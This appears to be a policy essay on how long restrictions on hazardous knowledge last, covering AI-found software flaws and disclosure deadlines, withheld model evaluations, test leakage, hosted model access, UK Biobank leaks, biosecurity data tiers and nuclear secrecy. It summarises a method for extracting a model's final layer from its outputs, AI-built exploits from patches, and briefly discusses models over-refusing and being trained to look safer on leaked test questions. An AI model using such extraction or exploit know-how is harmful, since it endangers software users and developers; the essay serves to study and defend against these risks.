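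Maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, described the same change. Willy Tarreau, quoted in Willison (2026), said the kernel's security list had gone from two or three reports a week to between five and ten a day in about two years. He said duplicates, which had never happened before, were arriving daily. Another maintainer, Greg Kroah-Hartman, writing as greg k-h (2026), said the duplicates came within a few days of each other, before the first fix was in place. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) reported that Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained of "enormous duplication" from people using the same tools.

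Another contributor to *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* disagreed, having sent about a dozen flaws to one large project without anyone calling one a duplicate. A dozen flaws are too few to estimate a duplicate rate of a few percent, although at the Samba rate about four duplicates would be likely. The rate also probably varies a lot between projects, because thousands of people point AI tools at Linux and far fewer at an obscure library.

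*HoF-Bench* (2026) was a more controlled test of whether models well short of the best could find flaws that AI had already found. No single run found most of the flaws, but repeated runs did, and combining models helped because they tended to miss different ones. The benchmark gave the models the faulty files, so it didn't test whether they could search a large program. Even so, an attacker doesn't need the model that first found a flaw to find it again.

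In October, three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a programming language used to build many websites, within six weeks. Lbath and colleagues note that attackers were trying to exploit the flaw before the embargo ended.

### Thousands of reports and few fixes

Anthropic reported that by 22 May, most of the roughly 50 organisations using Mythos Preview had each found hundreds of serious flaws in their own software, and that checking and fixing them was now the slow part. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with an older Claude model.

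Large companies seem to have coped with finding more flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared 13 American firms that had early access against Chinese and Russian technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed relative to the others and took no longer to fix them. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%.

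The exploited share fell because firms disclosed more flaws, while the number exploited did not change. If a firm discloses two and a half times as many flaws and attackers exploit as many as before, the exploited share drops by 60%. The study is good evidence that the extra disclosures did not help attackers, but weaker evidence that customers became safer, since Mosk could not observe whether they installed the patches. Outside researchers who had worked only on these firms' code also shifted their attention, reporting 57% fewer flaws in it and about two and a half times as many in other companies' products.

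The volunteers who maintain much of the world's open-source software have fared worse. Anthropic scans this software itself, sends the results to maintainers, and publishes running totals (Anthropic, 2026).

| Stage reached by 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms as real | 6,009 |
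| Reported to maintainers, with or without review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

*PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) argues for measuring delivery, acknowledgement, acceptance and repair separately. These totals show why, as maintainers had answered 71% of the reports but fixed only 12% of the flaws. Some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

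Many of the reports were recent, and some of those sent without review will turn out to be mistaken, so the final share fixed should be higher. Repair rates also seem to depend on how a report arrives. Lbath and colleagues calculated that maintainers had fixed 25% of the flaws that an outside firm had checked first and 5% of those that Anthropic sent directly. Maintainers had fixed 94% of the flaws reported by Google's Big Sleep project, which had sent only 87 reports. Low repair rates for bulk reports also predate the use of AI to find flaws. Between 2019 and 2023, developers fixed 26% of the flaws reported by syzbot, an automated tester for the Linux kernel, within 90 days.

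By November, about 4,460 reported flaws had no known patch. If all of them are real, outsiders would find between 60 and 240 of them in any 90 days at the older rates, or almost 1,500 at the Samba rate.

### Proving a finding without revealing it

Anthropic has to keep most of these findings secret, which makes its claims about them hard to check. It partly solves this with cryptographic commitments, which use a hash function to turn a document of any length into a short string of characters. The same document always produces the same string, but even a tiny edit changes the string completely, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the document from the string.

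Anthropic records each flaw's location, a description and the steps to reproduce it in a fixed format, and at first publishes only the document's hash. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company adds the finding's status and severity to the public ledger once it has told the maintainer. When the disclosure window closes, it normally releases the document, and anyone can check it against the published hash. Because each document contains pages of detail, an attacker can't use the hash to test guesses about which program an entry refers to. The ledger had 7,349 entries on 2 November.

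A matching hash proves that Anthropic had written the document by the time it published the hash and has not edited it since. It doesn't prove that the flaw was real or serious, or that the date beside the entry is correct. That date comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash first appeared, so anyone trying to settle who found a flaw first would need an old copy of the ledger.

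The ledger also lets outsiders see when Anthropic misses its own deadlines. In June, Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, counted ten findings that had passed the 90-day limit without publication and 168 more that would reach it within a month (*Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*). He also noticed that some patches were older than Anthropic's reports of the flaws, which suggests that others had found those flaws first.

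### The patch gap

A published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. Developers of open-source software usually publish a fix in the shared code before they send it to users as an update, and the time between the two is called the patch gap. Anthropic measured a median patch gap of 19 days for the Firefox fixes it studied, and considered Firefox close to the best case because it updates itself.

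Turning a published fix into an attack used to take an expert a lot of time. Ament and colleagues at Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 on six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October. They gave it the information that was public when each version came out and up to 48 hours to build a working attack in an offline copy of the browser. It succeeded against all six versions, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours.

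Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, but the researchers spent more than $100,000 in total, mostly on building the test environment and on earlier attempts. An attacker would also have to pay for some of that, though only once. The attacks on the newest versions also depended on a second flaw that was not yet public. Epoch reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, so later attempts should be harder. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome browser failed after the researchers had spent roughly another $100,000.

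Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week. A week is still longer than 48 hours, so the researchers suggested that developers keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship them. Keeping fixes private is difficult for a project whose volunteers do all their work in public.

### What the October disclosures mean

The number of new entries in the public register of software flaws had already been rising all year when the critical flaws of "Black October" appeared. Lbath and colleagues counted 4,302 new entries in January and 16,949 in October.

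These flaws existed before anyone reported them, so the count reflects how hard people were looking and how good their tools had become. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues hopefully that defenders can find every flaw if finding them becomes easy for everyone. When only a patient expert can find a flaw, the attacker has the advantage, because one is enough. Lambert took reports of overworked emergency responders as a sign that the system was working. The opposing worry is that every disclosure also informs attackers, who need only one user who hasn't updated.

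Statistics on how quickly attackers exploit software flaws seem to contradict each other. Lbath and colleagues found that the typical delay between a flaw's publication and its listing as exploited had stayed between two and five days since 2022. VulnCheck found that the median had fallen from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) reports a fall from 771 days in 2018 to zero.

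The sources differ partly because they count different things. Lbath and colleagues left out flaws that attackers took more than 90 days to exploit, so they could easily miss a fall from 120 to 80 days. *Certifying Ghosts* starts from 2018 and argues that the time for patching had already run out for reasons unrelated to AI. VulnCheck traced 1,061 flaws from the first half of 2026 to AI tools and confirmed attacks on 14 of them, or 1.3%. Joos (2026), in *AI finds plenty of security flaws*, noted that this was about the usual rate.

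None of these figures covers October. VulnCheck's end in June, and Lbath and colleagues' figures on attacks end in mid-July, before anyone could download GLM-5.3. The NCSC's November warning covers that period, but the attacks it described used familiar weaknesses. For now, the October wave is strong evidence that flaws have become easy to find, but it tells us little about how much damage follows.

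### Shorter deadlines

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced a shorter schedule on 16 November. The company said a 90-day window had made sense when a flaw could be expected to stay private for months, but it was now seeing more flaws rediscovered, though it gave no figure.

| | Old limit | Reports from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a serious flaw | 90 days | 30 days |
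| Publishing any other flaw | 90 days | 45 days |
| Calling in an outside coordinator if the maintainer is silent | 30 days | 15 days |
| Publishing full technical details after a patch | 45 days | 30 days |
| Publishing a flaw that attackers are already using | 7 days | 7 days |

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* lets a maintainer who is making progress ask for 14 more days. Anthropic will also negotiate longer periods for software that is hard to update, such as systems that run critical infrastructure.

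Many makers will struggle to meet the new limits. The Zero Day Initiative passes researchers' findings to makers and allows 120 days for a fix. In a sample of 1,417 of its cases, Lbath and colleagues found that the median time to a fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year since 2016. At that pace, most flaws would be published unpatched under the new limits. Chrome's developers have been faster, fixing flaws that name an AI finder in 16 to 26 days. Anthropic reported in May that serious flaws found by Mythos took two weeks to patch on average. But maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 it had sent them by then, so the average did not yet include the slow cases.

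A 30-day embargo does not bring the risk down to the older estimates either. At the Samba rate, there is a 13% chance that someone else finds a flaw within 30 days, more than twice the 90-day chance under the highest of the older estimates. The embargo would have to end after about three days to reduce the risk to RAND's 1.4%.

Some maintainers would therefore drop the embargo. In April, Lang (2026), who works on cryptography at Red Hat, supported treating any flaw found with AI as already public, and the Linux maintainers now ask people who report flaws to do so. Bagnall saw a reason to keep coordinating at least the fixes, because if AI can turn a patch into an attack within hours, everyone who ships the affected software needs to update at the same time. He also doubted that one rule would suit every project, since an engineer may spend months planning an upgrade to a cloud system, while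 a small desktop program updates itself.

Anthropic's existing reports show how hard any deadline is to enforce. In November the company was still withholding serious flaws that had passed the 90-day limit, and it gave their maintainers another 30 days. Zorz (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that those flaws had outlasted a deadline three times as long as the new one. Extending a deadline is easy to defend when the alternative is to expose a volunteer's users, but maintainers learn from it that the date can move.

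Anthropic also later loosened the confidentiality agreements that its first Mythos partners had requested, to let them share their findings more widely, according to Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens*. Financial regulators had been privately pressing for this, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*.

### Capability results that stay out of public reports

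Developers and government institutes also withhold findings about the models themselves. They commonly publish a score but withhold the questions, the model's answers and any working attack. In November, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber the top cyber-risk rating in its Preparedness Framework. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reported that the model had also reproduced 1,724 flaws in the Linux kernel and written 948 working attacks. These totals are of little use to an attacker. Mozilla received the details of the Firefox flaws, with suggested fixes.

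AISI also withheld the names of the five models it tested when it published its first results in May 2024. It reported how the models scored on more than 600 private questions on chemistry and biology, but readers could not tell which company's model had earned which score.

The strictest restrictions apply to test results on nuclear weapons. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) has tested Anthropic's models since 2024. According to Anthropic's report on Claude 4, the company does not publish the results and receives only general scores and guidance from the agency. Anthropic therefore has only partial access to findings about its own model, because its staff are not cleared to learn which answers were dangerous.

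In 2025, the competing developers in the Frontier Model Forum agreed to share with each other information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. California's SB 53, passed the same year, lets large developers remove material from their published safety reports to protect public safety or trade secrets. They must describe and justify what they removed, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

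Unlike a software flaw, a capability result rarely has a set publication date. No patch makes it permanently harmless, since the next model may be better at the same task, and a different developer may train that model. When anything is released, it is usually something developed from the result. In 2025, Anthropic and the NNSA announced a classifier that separates worrying questions about nuclear technology from ordinary ones, with 96% accuracy in early tests. Other developers could adopt the approach without seeing the results that led to it.

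When test results are withheld, the public has to take a developer's word for what its tests found, including when it reports that a model is safe. A developer could hide an embarrassing result as easily as a dangerous one. Publishing a hash of the full results, as Anthropic does for software flaws, would at least prevent anyone from changing them undetected before an official asks to see them.

### Why private tests wear out

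Test questions are worth keeping private even when they are harmless, because a model that has trained on them can score well from memory. Suppose a model would get a proportion *a* of unseen questions right, a proportion *c* of the test has leaked into its training data, and it gets a proportion *m* of those leaked questions right. Its score will be

(1 − *c*)*a* + *cm*

If a model has trained on a fifth of the questions in a test, and answers 95% of those and half of the rest correctly, it will score 59%.

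Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, tested whether models had memorized GSM8k, a popular public test, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). They wrote more than 1,000 new problems to match GSM8k and kept them private. Some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems. The drop tended to be larger for models that were better at reproducing GSM8k questions word for word, which suggests memorization. The strongest models of the time lost little accuracy. Zhang and his colleagues said they would publish the new problems once open models had nearly mastered them, or on a fixed date.

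GSM8k was public from the start, so its questions could easily reach training data. Private tests leak more slowly, as they are used. To test a hosted model, an evaluator has to send the questions to the developer's computers, so some testers kept their questions away from Fable 5. Papers also reveal sample questions, and contractors who write questions for one test may write them for another.

Leaked questions can skew a test of dangerous abilities in either direction. A model that has memorized the answers looks more dangerous than it is, which might lead its developer to restrict it unnecessarily. If the developer has instead trained the model to refuse the leaked questions, it will look safer than it is, because an attacker will word the request differently.

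Evaluators can replace the leaked questions, but the new scores can't be compared with the old ones. AISI's estimates of the open-weight lag depend on giving the same tasks to models released months apart. Each time AISI changes the tasks, it has to retest the older models, which their developers may have withdrawn.

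## Which designs last

Every use of a private test exposes its questions to someone. Most restricted items similarly become less secret with use, so a custodian has to choose how much each use reveals. Five design features affect how long a restriction lasts and how much harm follows when it fails.

The most important design choice is probably whether users receive a copy, because a custodian can close an account but can't recall a file. A leak also tends to happen sooner when more people have access. If the custodian can withdraw access, it can end misuse once it notices. If it states a release condition in advance, outsiders know what they are waiting for and are more likely to notice if the custodian changes its mind. A leak does less damage when the knowledge is of little use without scarce materials or skill.

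The table gives the time until outsiders first had the item or a close equivalent, or until the custodian released it.

| Restricted item | Who had access | How long it held | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium bomb design, 1944–45 | Project staff | About a year | A spy gave it to the Soviet Union |
| Hydrogen bomb principle, 1951 | Cleared staff | About 3 years | Soviet physicists worked it out; a US magazine printed it in 1979 |
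| Public-key cryptography, 1970 | GCHQ staff | Nearly 7 years | Academics rediscovered it |
| Differential cryptanalysis, 1974 | IBM and the NSA | 16 years | Academics rediscovered it |
| H5N1 papers, 2011 | Authors and reviewers | 4 and 6 months | The advisory board reversed its advice |
| Botulinum toxin sequence, 2013 | A few laboratories | About 2 years | An existing antitoxin worked, which met the release condition |
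| Full GPT-2 model, 2019 | A few partners | 6 months | Two students published a working copy |
| LLaMA weights, 2023 | Approved applicants, who got copies | 7 days | Someone leaked them |
| AlphaFold 3, 2024 | Website users, with daily limits | Under 4 months | Baidu published its own version |
| UK Biobank's platform data, 2024 | Hosted users, who could download results | 20 months at most | Users exported records and offered them for sale |
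| Microsoft's protein designs, 2025 | Approved applicants, who get copies | 14 months so far | Still restricted |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Hosted partners | Under a day for access, under 5 months for ability | Outsiders reportedly got in; Z.ai published a model that came close |
| Typical software flaw | The software's maker | Up to 90 days | A fix or a deadline |

### Hosted access to models

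Hosted access has a good record of protecting model weights. OpenAI opened hosted access to GPT-3 in June 2020, and as far as the public knows, its weights have never leaked. But by July 2022 anyone could download BLOOM, a model of about the same size built by an international group of researchers. BLOOM was weaker on many tests in English, so two years is only a rough figure for how long GPT-3's abilities stayed restricted.

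A hosted model also reveals a little about its weights with each answer. To choose the next token, a language model multiplies a list *h* of *d* internal numbers by a matrix *W*, which has a row for each token in its vocabulary:

*z* = *Wh*

The result *z* is a list of scores, one per token. A vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, while *d* is one or two thousand in a small model. If someone collects more than *d* full lists of scores, the lists will all lie in a space of *d* dimensions. This reveals *d* and, apart from an unknown change of coordinates, *W*. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used this method on two small OpenAI models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), for less than $20. They recovered only the last layer, which is useless alone. OpenAI and Google then restricted the features that had made the method cheap.

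The bigger advantage of hosting is that a leak need not be permanent. Suppose outsiders get into a hosted model twice a year on average, and the custodian takes two weeks to notice and shut them out each time. Outsiders then have access about 7% of the time. If users hold copies instead and leak them at the same rate, outsiders have a 98% chance of getting the model within two years, and they keep it. The custodian's response time matters as much as the leak rate. If it were six months, outsiders would have access to the hosted model half the time.

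Hosting a model does not protect its answers, which other developers can use for distillation, or what users learn from them. It also makes honest users depend on the custodian. When Anthropic switched off two models in June 2026, approved partners lost access to Mythos 5 along with everyone else.

### UK Biobank's move to a hosted platform

A secure research environment applies the same idea to data. Researchers run their programs on the custodian's computers, and only results that pass a check can leave. The environment's security depends heavily on that check, as shown by the case of UK Biobank, a charity that holds health, genetic and lifestyle data on 500,000 British volunteers.

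From 2012 to 2024, tens of thousands of approved researchers downloaded UK Biobank's data, without names or addresses, and promised to delete it when their projects ended. UK Biobank (2026) explained in its oversight committee's report that it built a hosted platform mainly because whole-genome data was too large to download. The platform opened in 2021, and UK Biobank made it the default for all data in mid-2024.

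The change did not affect the copies researchers already had. About 1,500 institutions had permission to download data before it. By June 2026, about 700 institutions whose agreements had run out had still not confirmed that they had deleted their data. About 200 others had exemptions that let them keep downloading.

Some of those copies reached the public by accident. Journals often require researchers to publish their code, and some researchers uploaded participants' records along with it. In March 2026 the Guardian found dozens of such cases, according to Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online*. One file covered more than 400,000 people. UK Biobank suspended a major US university because one researcher had been careless.

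The platform blocked downloads of the original files, but researchers had to be able to take out their results, and no one checked whether a file labelled as results contained participants' records. In March, medConfidential's *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) noted that the platform seemed to lack output checking.

On 14 April an anonymous researcher, apparently in China, told UK Biobank that its data was for sale on Xianyu, a marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff found more than 160 listings that looked relevant. Most offered advice or public statistics, but three appeared to offer participants' records, and one of those advertised the records of all 500,000 participants. UK Biobank believes someone altered the records in each case and then exported them. In two cases, the institutions said someone not registered on the project had used a registered colleague's account.

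These exports allow a rough estimate of the leak rate for a hosted dataset. UK Biobank emailed 28,582 researchers when it closed the platform. If that many had access throughout the 20 months after it blocked downloads, three leaks give a rate of 63 per million person-years. That falls between Grimes's estimates of 4 for the PRISM surveillance programme and 245 for the FBI's forensic evidence. The true rate could be much higher, because UK Biobank had missed the listings in its own monitoring, and its outside risk expert said it might never have learned of them without the tip.

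UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data, and it knows of no case in which someone identified a participant from its data without the participant's help. Much of its account relies on what the institutions told it, which it could not check independently.

UK Biobank closed the platform on 23 April and told researchers to expect it back in early May, then later moved the date to September. Its *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* listed three conditions: outside experts had to confirm that the platform was secure, the bodies that supply health records had to approve, and each project and institution had to comply with its obligations. On 22 October the charity announced that a security firm had confirmed the platform was secure. Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源* (2026) reported in mid-November that the approvals were still outstanding. The notice for the University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users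 Dec meeting* (2026), set for 16 December, describes a staged reopening. The dates slipped by months, but UK Biobank seems to have kept to its conditions, which is better than reopening on time without meeting them.

Collins (2026) wrote in *UKB-RAP* that researchers will not be able to download results at first. Staff will then check a limited number of files by hand until an automated system is ready, which UK Biobank hopes will be in early 2027. Checking every file by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff. Some files are also hard to check. An AI model trained on participants' records may be able to reproduce them, so a researcher who downloads the model's weights may also be taking the records.

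Inoue (2026) concluded in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures* that oversight has to continue after people have been vetted and given access. In July 2026, the British government published guidance on giving approved users access to genetic data (Department of Health and Social Care, *Safeguarding UK human genomic data*).

### Biosecurity Data Levels

UK Biobank restricts data to protect its participants, whereas Bloomfield and colleagues want to restrict some data because of what an AI model could learn from it. They propose five Biosecurity Data Levels, with stricter controls for riskier data.

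| Level | Data covered | Condition for access | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below, which is most biological data | None | Optional monitoring |
| 1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access | Usage logs, download limits, alerts for unusual behaviour |
| 2 | Data on how viruses that could cause animal pandemics jump between species, survive in the environment or escape detection | Verified identity | Hardware keys, hidden marks that identify leaked copies |
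| 3 | Data on how viruses that infect humans spread, cause disease, evade immunity or resist treatment | Approval of the intended use | Secure research environment, decoy records |
| 4 | Data on variants of potential pandemic viruses that are more transmissible, more harmful or better at evading immunity than natural strains | Screening in advance | As level 3, with facial recognition and monitoring shared between institutions |

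Users could generally receive copies at levels 1 and 2, but would work inside a secure environment at levels 3 and 4. This puts the most expensive controls where a leak would do the most harm. The environment would check outputs for dangerous sequences or instructions and stop users from taking out the weights of models trained on high-hazard data. UK Biobank's experience suggests these checks need to work from the first day.

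The levels would apply only to new data, because nobody can withdraw data that is already public. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, and scientists would classify their data before collecting it. In support of the principle, *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) notes that more than 100 researchers had endorsed a call to prevent harmful uses of such AI systems.

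The boundaries between levels are still guesses. They are based on the assumption that laboratory measurements of what a virus does are more dangerous than its sequence, but some models already predict how well a virus will do from sequences alone. If that approach keeps improving, level 1 data will need stronger protection than the plan gives it, and level 1 covers far more researchers than the higher levels.

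*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises a practical objection. The plan would lift restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, but someone has to decide when an outbreak qualifies. Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020, and the World Health Organization did not declare an emergency until 30 January. An exemption that waited for the declaration would have delayed vaccine developers by almost three weeks. The board could avoid this by exempting any new human virus immediately and restricting the data later if necessary, although by then many people would have copies.

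### Microsoft, *Science* and IBBIS

The H5N1 advisory board asked for a secure way to share a paper's sensitive details but never got one. In October 2025, a group led by Microsoft researchers set up a small version of such a system.

Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen orders for dangerous sequences. Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and their co-authors used open-source AI tools to redesign 72 harmful proteins, producing more than 70,000 variants that had different sequences but might work like the originals. They made none of the proteins. The screening software missed many of the variants. The group treated this as a software flaw and privately told the makers, who improved their tools before *Science* published the paper. The improved tools caught an average of 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to work.

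Full data from the study would help other researchers improve screening, but it would also show an attacker which variants get through. The group therefore gave the sensitive data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), an independent organisation in Geneva. IBBIS divides the material into tiers by hazard. Applicants state who they are, where they work and what they want the material for, and a committee of biosecurity experts decides whether to grant access. Approved applicants sign an agreement that includes confidentiality terms.

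Microsoft funded the scheme with an endowment to IBBIS, so it doesn't depend on fees or yearly grants. The agreement allows IBBIS to declassify material when the risk has fallen. It also allows IBBIS to pass custody to another trusted organisation if IBBIS closes, which few access restrictions provide for.

The group had several advantages over the H5N1 board. It agreed on the arrangement with *Science* before publication, few people needed the withheld files, and a single body outside government handled every request. Microsoft said it believed this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access for such a hazard, and other authors and journals could copy the arrangement.

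The IBBIS arrangement is weaker as a barrier. Approved users receive copies of the files, so IBBIS relies on a contract that could be hard to enforce in another country. A skilled person could also use the public design tools to generate new variants without the files, but would find it harder to tell which ones the screening software misses. Release depends on a judgement about risk, with no set date, and an IBBIS employee co-wrote the paper. No leak has become public in the first 14 months, which is encouraging but would be likely anyway with so few users.

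### Nuclear weapons

Governments have tried much harder to keep nuclear weapons research secret than anyone has with AI or biology research. In August 1945, days after bombing Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the US government published the Smyth Report, an official account of the bomb project. It explained the physics and the organisation of the work but left out how to build the bomb. A law passed the next year made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, with no expiry date.

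Exact dimensions, materials and test data for modern nuclear weapons have largely stayed secret, but the main ideas have spread. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, had described the plutonium bomb to Soviet intelligence by June 1945, before the first test. American physicists found the principle of the hydrogen bomb in 1951, and Soviet physicists had it by 1954. In 1979 the US government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an account of that principle, but dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

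Methods for making bomb fuel have also spread. In the 1970s the engineer A. Q. Khan took designs for uranium centrifuges from the Netherlands to Pakistan, and his network later sold the technology to other countries.

In 1970 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Defense Department, thought that classified technical information was unlikely to stay secret for five years. The task force, led by the physicist Frederick Seitz, thought it more reasonable to assume that others would learn it in as little as one year, through spying or their own discoveries. If secrets lasted one year on average and the chance of losing one stayed constant, only 0.7% would last five years. The task force also thought that the government could usefully cut the amount of classified scientific and technical information by as much as 90%. It based its estimate of how long secrets last on expert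 judgement rather than a count of cases. Most of the AI restrictions in the table ended sooner.

Yet only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, which suggests that something other than secrecy held the rest back. In the 1960s, Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, tested how much secrecy mattered by asking a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources. In about three years they produced a plausible plutonium design, but they would still have needed the plutonium to build it. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as roughly enough for a bomb, and producing either takes large and expensive plants.

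The Soviet Union had Fuchs's information in 1945 but did not test a bomb until August 1949, partly because it was short of uranium. Yuli Khariton, who led its weapons laboratory, recalled an estimate that uranium captured in Germany had saved about a year. Libya bought centrifuge parts and bomb drawings from Khan's network but was still far from having the fuel when it gave up its programme in 2003.

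Secrecy helped slow the spread of nuclear weapons by making the fuel harder to produce. In 1940 Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists got a worse result for graphite and relied on heavy water, which was scarce, although historians disagree about how much withholding the measurement mattered. Treaties, inspections and alliances also helped keep countries from building weapons. Japan and Germany could probably build a bomb but have chosen not to.

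The need for practical skill is also a barrier. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that documents alone are not enough to design a bomb, because designers rely on judgement they learn by working with experienced colleagues. Whether a similar argument holds for biology is now disputed. Chan and colleagues consider laboratory skill a substantial barrier, but they also cite an analysis that calls it overstated and reports that current AI models can accurately guide someone through recovering live poliovirus from commercial DNA. Chan and colleagues describe DNA synthesis as a critical control point between a computer design and a physical organism.

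Model weights lack this second line of defence. Training a leading model takes scarce chips, but someone who steals the finished weights can copy them for almost nothing and rent the computers to run them. Exploiting a software flaw takes even fewer resources. The nuclear record is therefore a poor reason to expect AI secrets to stay safe for decades.

### Whether narrow, hosted, time-limited restrictions last longest

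The table supports only part of the claim that the best restriction covers few people, allows no copies to be handed out and has an end date.

Small groups seem to leak less. IBM and the NSA kept differential cryptanalysis secret for 16 years, while LLaMA, which was shared with a large group of applicants, leaked after a week. But shrinking the group prevents a leak only if it excludes the person who would have leaked. Fuchs worked at the centre of the bomb project, and almost any smaller group able to build the bomb would have included someone like him. Keeping the group small also does nothing to slow outsiders trying to reproduce the work. They reproduced AlphaFold 3 in less than four months, although nobody leaked it.

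Hosting a model or dataset makes it harder to copy, but doesn't stop others from developing an equivalent. GPT-3's weights appear to have stayed private for more than four years after the model lost its advantage. Hosting also doesn't prevent copying if users can export the data, as they still could from UK Biobank's nominally hosted platform.

A time limit makes a restriction more likely to succeed because the custodian has to keep the secret for less time, though it can't make the restriction last longer. Even at the high rate of rediscovery suggested for Samba, most software flaws would reach the end of a 90-day embargo before anyone else found them. The botulinum restriction also ended as planned, after its release condition was met. By contrast, the longest-kept secret in the table had no announced end date, and IBM's team confirmed it only after outsiders had published the attack.

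Narrow, hosted, time-limited restrictions are the most promising design if "last" means "last as long as the custodian needs", but the cases are too few and differ in too many other ways to prove it. Such restrictions still depend on outsiders taking longer to rebuild the work than defenders take to prepare.

### Secrets that nobody hears about

Any such comparison is biased, because successful secrets rarely become visible. GCHQ's work on public-key cryptography would not be in the table if the agency had never acknowledged it. In 2022 the US government had around 6,000 secrecy orders in force on patent applications, and the public can't tell how many of those inventions someone else has since made.

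Leaving out restrictions that are still in force makes the rest look short-lived. Suppose ten restrictions begin, five end after an average of six months, and the other five are still holding after two years. Someone who counts only the five that ended would put the mean life at six months. If the rate of ending is constant, the correct estimate divides the total time observed by the number of endings:

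(5 × 6 + 5 × 24) / 5 = 30 months

The estimate is five times longer, and it still leaves out restrictions that nobody outside knows about.

Some failures are just as hard to see. A spy who copies a model has no reason to disclose it, and UK Biobank learned of its leaks only because somebody wrote to report them. Restrictions that look successful may therefore have already failed. The two biases have opposite effects, and nobody knows which is larger.

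A public register of restrictions could reduce the problem. Custodians would record when each restriction began, what would end it and what happened to it, without revealing the restricted item. Anthropic's ledger of software flaws shows that a custodian can do something like this. A register would not help with secrets whose existence is itself sensitive, and those may last longest.

### The cost to researchers, and who gets vetted

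Restrictions also hurt the people they are meant to serve. Most of UK Biobank's users had broken no rules, but the closure stopped their analyses midway. Some wrote to say they would miss thesis or conference deadlines. The charity extended every project by six months, though this helps with paperwork more than with doctoral students' funding.

AI models that refuse too many questions have a similar effect. To help developers block less, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) sorted 542 test questions into three groups in *BioTIER*. Ordinary users should get no answers to the 249 most dangerous questions, and even biosecurity specialists should get them only after further vetting. Verified scientists should get answers to another 149, on subjects such as general methods of virus engineering. Models should always answer the remaining 144, which are harmless or only sound dangerous. Most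 biologists would then need no vetting.

Among those who do need vetting, large institutions can pass it more easily than small ones. If security staff and equipment cost a laboratory $60,000 a year, that is $1,000 per person for a group of 60 and $20,000 per person for a group of three. Large institutions also have lawyers to negotiate agreements, and reviewers who are unsure will tend to favour applicants they have heard of.

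Bloomfield and colleagues propose using public money to build a secure environment that small laboratories could use for a fee. Under their plan, officials would have to answer requests within a guaranteed time, and applicants could appeal to a neutral body. The rules would be as objective as possible, so that officials have less scope to favour well-known applicants. By comparison, committees at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) can take months to decide on access to genetic data, and scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary.

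These remedies help a small American laboratory more than a small Nigerian one. Hosted access could narrow the gap if someone pays for the computing, because users work on the custodian's computers and need only an internet connection. Wellcome, a medical charity, has funded computing credits for UK Biobank's users. Reviewers from more countries would also help, because they can better judge whether an unfamiliar institution is genuine.

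Money and better reviewers don't help people whose country is excluded. In April 2025 NIH barred institutions in six countries, including China, Russia and Iran, from its controlled-access data. The UK Biobank leaks will strengthen the case for such bans, because the three listings were traced to Chinese hospitals, several of which UK Biobank has banned. But the researcher who reported the first listing was apparently also in China.
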